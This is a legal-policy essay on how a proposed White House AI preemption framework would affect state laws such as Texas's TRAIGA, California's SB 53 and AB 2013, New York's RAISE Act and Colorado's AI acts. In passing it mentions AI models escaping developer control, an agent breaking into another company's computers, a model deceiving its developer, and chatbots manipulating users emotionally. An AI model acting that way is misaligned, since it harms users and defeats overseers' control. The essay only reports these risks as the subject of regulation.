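The third exception covers "requirements governing a state's own use of AI". A legislature could still forbid police to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or require a caseworker to review every denial of benefits that an AI system recommends. It could also ban chatbots from public schools. These laws can single out AI and impose heavy burdens, because the exception depends only on whose use they govern.

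The exception for a state's own use of AI would protect many statutes, and lawyers have not disagreed much about it. It would cover a rule for public hospitals, but a state would need another defense to apply the same rule to private ones.

This distinction would divide the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act contains rules for government bodies and rules for private parties, and only the state attorney general can enforce them.

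| TRAIGA's rule | Who must obey it | Likely result under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting with AI | Government agencies | Survives |
| No "social scoring" of people by their behavior or characteristics | Government bodies | Survives |
| Limits on using AI to identify people from biometric data | Government bodies | Survives |
| Tell patients when AI is used in their care | Health care providers | Exposed when the provider is private |
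| No AI intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Developers and deployers | Exposed, especially for developers |
| No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully | Developers and deployers | Exposed for developers; probably safe for deployers |

Texas's disclosure rule for health care providers burdens a lawful activity, because a doctor may read a scan without AI and does not have to tell the patient how it was read. Texas would have to argue that the rule protects consumers or that its burden is not undue. If Texas failed, Texans would no longer have a right to know that a private clinic had used AI in a diagnosis, though they would still have a right to know that a state agency's chatbot was AI.

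The framework would preempt Texas's rule on discrimination for developers but not for deployers. The rule forbids people to "develop or deploy" AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. For deployers, this adds little to existing civil rights law and does not restrict anything that would be lawful without AI. For developers, it directly regulates how AI is built, which the framework would forbid states to do. Preempting that part would change little, because a company that deliberately built a discriminatory hiring tool and used it on its own applicants would still break general law.

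TRAIGA is already largely consistent with the framework's third prohibition, because it gives a company a defense when another person uses the company's system in a way the act forbids.

### Using purchases to influence developers

States spend large sums on software, so a state that could not regulate AI developers might put its rules into contracts instead. It could refuse to buy from any company that did not publish a safety plan. Companies could decline the business, but they might comply to win a large state's contracts.

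The Supreme Court has distinguished between buying and regulating in cases about federal labor law, an area where states have little room to make their own rules. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken the National Labor Relations Act three times within five years. The state said it was only choosing its suppliers. The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the policy, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish violations of labor law, whether or not they affected the goods it bought.

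The Court reached the opposite result in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor under a court order and needed the work done on time. It required contractors to accept a labor agreement that included a ten-year promise not to strike. The Court unanimously allowed this because the agency was managing its own project, as a private owner might.

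A state buying AI would be safest limiting its conditions to the product and the job it will do. A benefits agency buying a chatbot could require the vendor to test it on benefits questions, keep records of its answers and correct errors within a day. Private companies ask for similar terms. But a state that refused to deal with any developer that had broken California's frontier-model law would be repeating Wisconsin's mistake. The framework's text suggests a similar distinction, since a condition on everything a vendor does is not a requirement about the state's "own use".

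States would have to be especially careful with purchasing conditions that touch foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had authorized. A developer challenging a broad purchasing rule would use the White House's foreign-policy argument about AI development.

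General-purpose models make it harder to distinguish purchasing from regulation, because a developer often sells the same model to everyone. If a state demanded changes to the model it bought, the developer might make them for all its customers. That alone should not turn a purchase into regulation, since large private buyers influence products in the same way. A court would look for a reason connected with the state's own needs. A public school system could easily justify asking whether a tutoring chatbot will produce sexual content, but it would struggle to explain why the contract should depend on whether the vendor's unreleased models could help someone design a virus.

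## Regulating AI development

The framework would forbid states to regulate AI development at all, but would prohibit state laws about AI use only if they "unduly burden" that use. A state purchasing rule about a vendor's unreleased models would therefore look suspicious.

If Congress copied this wording, a state law regulating AI development would be preempted even if compliance cost almost nothing or the law prevented deaths. A court would only have to decide whether the law regulates development. Companies would therefore have good reason to argue that any state law they disliked regulates development, because a law regulating use would be preempted only if its burden was undue.

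A state could reply that the White House's central recommendation covers only laws that "impose undue burdens", so a light rule on development should survive. That reading is reasonable for a policy paper but would be weaker for a statute, because courts usually assume that lawmakers who include a qualifier in one clause and omit it from the next did so deliberately. The White House's reason for the prohibition on regulating development, that development is "inherently interstate", also has little to do with how burdensome a law is.

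### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws most exposed to preemption are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, a week after the White House published the framework.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws and finds that most of the amendments brought New York's closer to California's. The legislature dropped two rules from the original RAISE Act, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

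The two laws now use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

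California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The plan must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow the plan, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

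When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes how any outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report that includes facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

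The amended New York law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of this. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
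| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Filing required to develop a frontier model in the state | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, plus a share of the regulator's costs |

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

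Neither law specifies which tests a developer must run or how safe a model must be, but some provisions concern development much more directly than others. New York's filing requirement is the most vulnerable to preemption, because a large company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing. A court would almost certainly consider that a regulation of development.

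The bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk are safer from preemption because they resemble ordinary deception law. If a state lost its ban, it could often bring a similar case under its consumer protection statute. Both laws have severability clauses, so a court could strike down the filing requirement and leave the ban on misleading statements in force.

### What lawyers predicted

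Kilpatrick Townsend says the California and New York laws "would be preempted" because the White House targeted laws that regulate AI development. It says the same of Colorado's 2024 act, although much of that act concerned how businesses used AI to make decisions. The firm does not consider whether a law that mainly requires disclosure regulates development.

Just Security is just as firm that laws requiring frontier developers to report on safety are first among those the White House wants to displace. But it also says courts would struggle to classify a law that requires developers to report their safety tests but doesn't require any tests, which is close to what SB 53 does. The White House may know which laws it wants to remove without having written a rule that clearly removes them.

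The other lawyers were more cautious. Bullock, writing before the framework, said only that SB 53 would "likely not" count as generally applicable. That would deprive California of one defense, but falling outside the exception would not by itself make the law preempted. DLA Piper, which guessed that the White House had Colorado's act in mind, mentioned SB 53 and the RAISE Act only as background. Cooley wrote that preemption could affect both laws and advised companies to keep complying. None of them predicted that either law would survive.

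### Where development ends

Just Security gives the example of a law that requires developers to report safety tests but not to run them. Such a law arguably regulates what a company tells the public, not how it develops AI, because a developer could build its model exactly as before and report that it had tested nothing. But lawyers ordinarily call disclosure rules regulation, and securities law consists largely of them. A company that would have to admit it ran no tests might also decide to run some, which is partly why states pass such laws.

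The result could depend on whether Congress preempts state laws "relating to" AI development or only those that "regulate" it. In *Morales*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted rules about fare advertising because the airline statute covers state laws "relating to" fares. Similar wording for AI development would almost certainly cover laws that require companies to report safety tests. If Congress used "regulate" instead, states would have more room to argue that such laws are not preempted. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still be more likely to be preempted than a law that only requires reporting, because they let the state fine a company for violating the company's own safety plan.

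Just Security also gives the example of a law that requires a bias audit of training data before a company releases a model to consumers. A state might argue that this law regulates only the release. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from animals that could not walk, and the ban's defenders called it a rule about sales. The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the ban, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it.

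The framework would probably preempt a state law requiring audits of training data for the same reason. A state worried about biased hiring could instead require employers to test an AI tool's decisions about their own applicants. That rule would govern the use of AI, so the state could at least argue that the burden was not undue.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, is closer to a pure disclosure law. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). The law covers systems released since 2022, and developers must publish again for each substantial modification, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

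California could argue that AB 2013 does not "regulate" AI development because, like an ingredient label, it requires a developer to disclose what went into a model but does not dictate how to build it. A company that trains a model and never releases it also has nothing to publish. A developer would answer that choosing data is a central part of building a model, and that a company forced to describe its data may choose differently. California's argument is still respectable, and stronger than the one it has for SB 53.

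xAI has already challenged AB 2013 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. A federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continued, objecting that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July, when a free-speech institute at Columbia University filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). A federal ban on regulating development would give xAI an easier argument, because it would no longer have to show that the law was unconstitutional.

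The boundary is hardest to draw when a company retrains a model after releasing it. Suppose a chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses of a drug and a state orders the company to prevent such recommendations. The order concerns a product already on the market, but the company may have to retrain the model to comply. If every rule that led to retraining counted as regulating development, the prohibition would cover almost any rule about what a model does. But if such rules never counted, a state could wait until a model was released and then dictate how the company trained the next version.

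A court might ask whether the state had specified a result or a method. A rule against recommending dangerous doses would regulate the product, while a rule requiring training only on approved medical textbooks would regulate development. This distinction would settle many cases, though a strict enough requirement about results can leave a company with only one method of meeting it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not separate the two stages. Both count later fine-tuning toward the 10²⁶ threshold and require a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model. Because later training could push a model over the threshold, Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the laws cover them. Just Security expects the two stages to become harder to separate as AI agents fine-tune themselves while they work.

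### White House pressure in Utah and Tennessee

The White House's lobbying in early 2026 suggests that it meant the framework to preempt disclosure laws. In February, it opposed Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) noted that the bill was similar to California's law.

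The White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" without explaining why. A source told Axios that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks but never proposed changes that would make the bill acceptable. The House majority leader, also a Republican, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)).

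A White House official later told NPR (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not pass child-safety laws. HB 286 included child-protection plans, so this statement makes most sense if the White House objected to the rest of the bill.

Events in Tennessee fit that explanation. When State Senator Ken Yager narrowed his bill in April, he said it now covered "only chatbots" and that he was acting "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning (Axios, *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*, 2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP: White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026) reported that the White House had also contacted legislators in Florida and Missouri about their AI bills.

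However, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a Tennessee bill that still required large frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed this text. He argued that the bill fit the federal exceptions because it dealt with child safety and transparency and set no rules for how companies build models.

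The two accounts may describe different drafts. Tennessee's House passed its version on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), while BillTrack50 (2026) lists a bill with the same title as dead on 24 April. If Doris was right, the White House accepted a narrow disclosure law for frontier developers in Tennessee two months after rejecting one in Utah.

The Utah bill is still the clearer evidence, because the White House rejected all of it in writing. But the memo does not mention development, and the White House may have objected to the bill because it would add to a patchwork of state laws. Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House AI advisor, had criticized California's law for that reason. A company could cite the rejection to show that the White House opposed disclosure laws, but not that it saw them as regulating development.

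### Is development "inherently interstate"?

The White House gave its reason for excluding states in a single clause, without spelling out the argument. The argument seems to start from the fact that AI development crosses state lines. A company may write its code in California, train a model in Texas and sell it everywhere. But carmakers and drug companies also operate across state lines, and states regulate parts of both industries.

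A more persuasive argument is that one state's rule about development can bind the whole country. A company can show a chatbot notice to people in Maine only, but it usually trains one model for everyone. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it can apply to a model trained in Texas. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, welcomed this kind of influence when he signed SB 53, speaking of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

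How much this matters depends on the rule. A New York ban on a type of training data would change the model people in Ohio get. If New York requires a company to publish a safety plan, people in Ohio get the same model and can also read the plan.

The White House also pointed to foreign policy and national security. Frontier models might help someone build a weapon, and a state that slowed American developers could help their Chinese competitors. But the California and New York laws both let companies withhold information to protect national security, and both exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Preparing for a catastrophe is also a normal use of a state's police powers, since a catastrophe would kill or injure people in particular states.

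The argument's conclusion is that states should stay out of AI development altogether. Just Security agrees that AI has interstate and geopolitical importance, but sees this as a reason Congress can or should regulate, not a reason states cannot. This limited point is sound, since Congress and the states regulate many of the same industries.

The White House could make a better argument from an 1852 Supreme Court case about harbor pilots in Philadelphia. The Court held that some subjects are national by nature and allow only one uniform system of rules, while others suit local rules. Under that approach, states may regulate an activity that crosses state lines unless different state rules cannot work side by side.

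A company can comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Reporting an incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and the company can publish one safety plan for both states. Other state rules about development could conflict directly. If one state required developers to remove information about race from training data and another required them to keep it, no single model could comply with both. The White House's argument is therefore strong against state rules that dictate a model's content, but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two laws its framework would most clearly affect.

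Congress could preempt either law without winning this argument. It can displace state rules even on subjects that states have the power to regulate, as long as it acts within its own powers, and its power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers frontier AI. Just Security's reply shows that preemption is a choice that its supporters have to justify.

### Can Congress ban state rules and set none?

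The White House proposed no federal rules on how companies develop AI, so Congress might forbid state rules without writing its own. The main obstacle to this is *Murphy v. NCAA*. A 1992 federal act had barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make betting a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its ban to legalize sports betting. The Supreme Court struck down the federal act because the act controlled which laws a state legislature could pass, instead of regulating bettors or casinos.

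The framework's prohibition is worded like the same kind of order, but so is the Airline Deregulation Act, which forbids states to enact or enforce certain laws. The Court explained in *Murphy* that this wording did not matter because the act in substance gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal constraints. Since that right belongs to private companies, the act is ordinary preemption.

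Congress could give AI developers the same kind of right. A state might object that federal regulators still supervised airlines' safety and could punish deceptive practices, and that Congress had regulated fares for decades before it decided that competition would work better. AI developers, by contrast, would have a right to build models with hardly any federal constraints written for them.

This objection would probably fail in court. *Murphy* does not require a minimum amount of federal regulation, and federal laws on matters such as fraud and exports would still apply to developers. Congress can also choose to leave an industry mostly unregulated. The airline example is more useful to the states as a political argument, because Congress removed state control over fares but kept federal control over safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both safety laws.

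### What would replace the frontier laws

A single national rule has advantages for managing catastrophic risk. An engineered virus would spread across state borders, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that a state emergency office lacks. In a crisis, a developer could report to one agency instead of reporting separately to California and New York. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, argued against Tennessee's bill by warning that the growing number of state AI laws adds to the burden of compliance.

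The California and New York frontier AI laws could also diverge. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) already calls New York's law "another unique state standard". New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, while California's law gives its regulator no comparable general power.

Both legislatures planned for a federal standard. Each law allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Congress could therefore create one national reporting system without preempting either law, if both states chose to accept it. California also barred its cities and counties from making separate rules about frontier developers' catastrophic risks, so its legislators evidently saw some value in uniformity.

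The framework contains no such federal standard. Its only recommendation specifically about frontier models is that national security agencies should be able to understand them and plan for "potential concerns", including by consulting developers. Developers would not have to publish a safety plan or report an incident. If Congress enacted the framework as written, it would preempt most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with any binding duty on developers.

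The largest developers would probably keep publishing safety plans, because they did so before either law required it. But a company could abandon its plan without risking a fine. Employees in California would lose specific protection against retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk, and the public would depend on companies to disclose their own accidents.

Those who argue for one national rule are thus arguing for something the framework does not offer. Some members of Congress tried to supply it in later drafts. A House proposal included duties on catastrophic risk (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), and a Senate proposal would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

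## Using AI for activity that is lawful without it

Under the White House framework, states should not be allowed to unduly burden the use of AI for activity that is lawful without it. For instance, if a landlord may compare rental applications by hand, a state should not make it unduly hard to compare them with software.

The principle is appealing because it makes a state explain whether it objects to an activity or only to a tool. A state that wants to stop landlords from rejecting families with children can forbid that for every landlord. If it restricts only landlords who use software, it may have a good reason, but it may also be protecting people who would lose business to the software. For example, an association of tax preparers might welcome a ban on AI tax advice even if the ban didn't help taxpayers.

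The principle is hard to apply because a court would have to imagine the same activity without AI, and the White House did not say how. Setting rents is lawful, but agreeing on rents with competitors is not, so the result can depend on how fully the court describes the activity. The result can also depend on who performs the activity. A licensed psychologist is allowed to treat depression without AI, but an engineer at a software company is not.

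### Risks that grow with scale

Just Security objects that the principle treats conduct with AI as equivalent to human conduct, although some of the risks differ in degree and in kind. One of its examples is pricing. Any business may set its own prices, but when competitors feed private data into a shared pricing algorithm, the software can coordinate their prices at a speed and scale that antitrust law was not designed to handle.

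Suppose ten landlords in one city report their rents and vacancies to the same software company, which recommends a rent to each of them. If the landlords have agreed to follow the recommendations, they are fixing prices. That is illegal with or without AI, so the principle would not protect them from state penalties, however heavy.

The objection is stronger when sellers have not agreed on prices. A shopkeeper who matches a rival's public prices normally breaks no law. A program can do the same every few minutes for thousands of products, and several such programs might lead to high prices that human shopkeepers could not sustain. A state that restricted these programs would burden something a person may lawfully do.

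California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, mostly avoids this problem. It forbids businesses to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and such an agreement would be unlawful even without the algorithm. It also covers "any methodology" that draws on competitors' data, so California could argue that the law applies generally, not just to AI. New York's 2025 law on rent-setting software is more exposed to preemption, because landlords can break it by following the recommendations of software that coordinates rents, even if they never speak to each other.

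Just Security's other example is emotional support. Anyone may comfort a friend, but AI systems that simulate a therapist can make users dependent on them or manipulate their emotions. A chatbot that encourages lonely users to avoid their families could harm far more people than a friend who gives the same advice. But a chatbot can also help many people who cannot afford a therapist, and its developer can correct a fault for every user at once.

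Just Security concludes that the principle would prevent states from regulating such risks. That is right if "unduly" refers only to the cost of compliance. It goes too far if "unduly" calls for balancing, because a state could cite the scale of the harm to defend its law. It might be reasonable to impose a rule on a service with millions of users even if the same rule would be absurd for one friend.

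### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, raised the same issue. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls it the broadest measure any state had enacted on how businesses use AI to make "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The act classified AI systems as "high-risk" if they made such decisions or were a substantial factor in them.

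Developers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in the client alert *米国司法省、コロラドAI法に異議を唱える訴訟においてxAIに参加* that developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy and tell consumers when AI was involved in a consequential decision about them. Reed Smith (2026) adds that deployers had to complete impact assessments and annual reviews, and give consumers a way to correct errors and have decisions reviewed.

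A bank would have had all the deployer's duties if it used AI to score mortgage applications, but none if its loan officers scored them by hand. Discrimination in lending is illegal either way, so the White House's principle would not protect it. But every bank that used high-risk AI would have had to do the paperwork, even if it never discriminated.

Colorado could have defended the difference by pointing to scale. A biased model can affect every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they see. A bank can also test a model on thousands of past applications, which it can't do with an officer's intuition. These are good reasons to require an impact assessment, though they don't show that Colorado needed every duty in the act.

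Several law firms named Colorado's act as a likely target of the framework, but they hedged. Reed Smith wrote that it "could be" in "the preemption crosshairs". DLA Piper and Ballard Spahr's blog, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), both connected the act with the White House's ban on regulating AI development, and the blog warned that a broadly worded ban could make the act unenforceable. Just Security said outright that the act would be preempted because it expressly targeted AI.

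None of them based the prediction on the principle about lawful activity, although that principle fits the deployers' duties best. A bank that buys a scoring model and writes an impact assessment is using AI rather than developing it, so a court applying the framework would have had more trouble striking down the bank's duties than the developers'.

### The lawsuit and the agreed halt

Colorado never enforced the 2024 act. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI sued on 9 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the lawsuit's grounds as the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act would force developers to redesign their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred.

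The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December order. The Justice Department (2026) raised two equal protection objections to the act. The act required companies to guard against unintentional differences in how their products affected racial groups or the sexes, which the department said would push companies to discriminate. The act also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination."

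Enforcement stopped three days later. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the parties' joint motion for a temporary halt. The magistrate judge noted that xAI did not oppose the pause and that it would spare everyone the cost of litigation. He did not discuss the constitutional claims, and no judge had ruled the act unconstitutional.

Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation nevertheless counts the case as the first legal challenge the department's task force "won". The department got what it wanted for the time being. The lawsuit's contribution to the act's repeal is less clear, because Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since 2024. In March, before xAI sued, Polis published a proposal to remove the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans.

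The halt also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. The order's wording is not limited to any company, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says the state promised not to enforce the act against xAI.

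The replacement law could therefore go unenforced for weeks or months after it takes effect. If Colorado adopted its final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the court would need more time to rule. Under the order, the attorney general could not later punish violations from that period.

### Whether the replacement would fare better

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

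葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out the new duties in detail. The main changes are:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | High-risk AI systems | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Developers | Use reasonable care against discrimination; disclose training and risks | Tell deployers about intended uses, known limits and categories of training data |
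| Deployers, before a decision | Risk policy, impact assessments and notice | Notice |
| Deployers, after an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data and a chance to appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and "meaningful human review" |

Consumers cannot sue under the replacement. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. If an automated decision breaks the state's existing anti-discrimination law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault.

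The attorney general proposed rules on 11 August. Proskauer (2026) warned that the law's "hybrid approach" would matter to organizations that had considered most state AI laws irrelevant to them. The law's reach depends largely on how strongly software must affect a decision to be covered. For example, a manager might read every job application but start with those that software ranked highest. The attorney general asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for such cases.

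A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the state held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a promise would not bind the office later, and that the state had not published an estimate of compliance costs. Technology and banking groups also worried that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

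Under the framework, the replacement would be easier to defend than the 2024 act, mainly because it burdens companies less. Companies no longer have to write impact assessments, and those that use automated tools can meet most of their duties with standard notices. The duty to explain a refusal adds little for lenders, since federal law already requires them to give rejected applicants the main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. It adds more for employers, who usually don't have to explain a rejection made without software.

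Human review is the most expensive of the new duties. A company that bought software to screen 5,000 applications may still have to pay people to review some of them. Under a balancing test, Colorado could argue that review is required only after an adverse decision, and that people have a strong interest in correcting a mistake that denied them a home or a job. That argument would not help if Congress preempted all state requirements beyond a national minimum.

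Colorado could also argue that the replacement is not an AI law. Its definition covers software that produces a score or recommendation by computation, which could include a simple formula. But a court might not be persuaded, because the replacement still treats a decision made with software differently from one made by a person alone, and the state repealed an AI act to pass it. The developers' duties could also still be preempted. The duty to describe training data to customers is similar to California's AB 2013, and a developer could again argue that it regulates AI development.

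### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has suggested that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, may already preempt parts of Colorado's law. It made this argument in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it proposed on 1 July by a vote of 2–0.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as possible. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal therefore deceives them. Errors caused by the limits of the technology are not deceptive. The FTC says that if a state law requires the secret steering, complying with that law does not excuse the deception, and federal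 law preempts the state law to the extent that they conflict.

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI system to rank applicants by expected sales. The developer fears liability in Colorado and quietly adjusts the rankings so that applicants of different races do equally well. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the recruiter, who expected a ranking based on sales alone. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the law that replaced Colorado's 2024 act can still make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a product, which is why the FTC's concern remains.

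The developer in this example could avoid the problem by telling the recruiter about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that a clear and persistent disclosure can prevent deception, though one buried in the terms of service may not be enough. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) concludes that a company can therefore obey both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's. The International Center for Law & Economics agreed in its comments that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

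The FTC's remaining argument is that Colorado's law obstructs Congress's purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests the commission might argue that the law pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But a law can impose a duty that is hard to explain without requiring deception. The replacement law also requires developers to describe their products' limits to deployers, and deployers to tell consumers about the software, so it should make secret steering of outputs less likely.

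Moriarty adds that later Supreme Court decisions have narrowed the kind of preemption the FTC relies on, and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called the doctrine "incoherent". The FTC says only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which leaves open whether any part of Colorado's law conflicts with one.

EPIC asked the commission to withdraw the statement. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the FTC cannot preempt state law with a policy statement and that obeying a state law is not deceptive. EPIC says reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law, and people who apply for jobs or loans expect not to face discrimination. It also argues that Section 5 itself probably prohibits algorithmic discrimination as an unfair practice. The FTC has taken action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid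 over facial recognition that harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers in particular.

EPIC's point about preemption is sound. The FTC could reply that the FTC Act itself preempts state law and the statement only explains how, but a court would then have to agree with the FTC's reading of the act. EPIC's point about expectations is less conclusive. The recruiter may expect the developer to obey Colorado law and still not realize that the rankings have changed. Disclosing the change would address that problem better than relying on a general expectation of lawful behavior.

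A group of State Attorneys General (2026) also urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, calling it wrong to assume that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal. Even if finalized, it would threaten far fewer state laws than an act based on the framework. The FTC's theory concerns laws that make companies secretly change what their systems produce, so it would not affect a duty to notify consumers or to have a person review a decision.

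### Hiring laws and California's rules

The White House's principle would also apply to narrower rules such as New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, to use certain automated tools to screen candidates. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require an audit if managers read every résumé themselves, even if the managers are biased.

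The city law therefore burdens an activity that is lawful without AI. The burden is not obviously undue, because an employer can keep using a tool regardless of the audit's findings, as long as its use doesn't break anti-discrimination law. Software is also easier to audit than people are, because an auditor can compare how often a tool selects men and women across thousands of applications, while a manager who hires two people a year leaves too little evidence. Small employers have the best argument against the law, since they pay for an audit but screen far fewer candidates.

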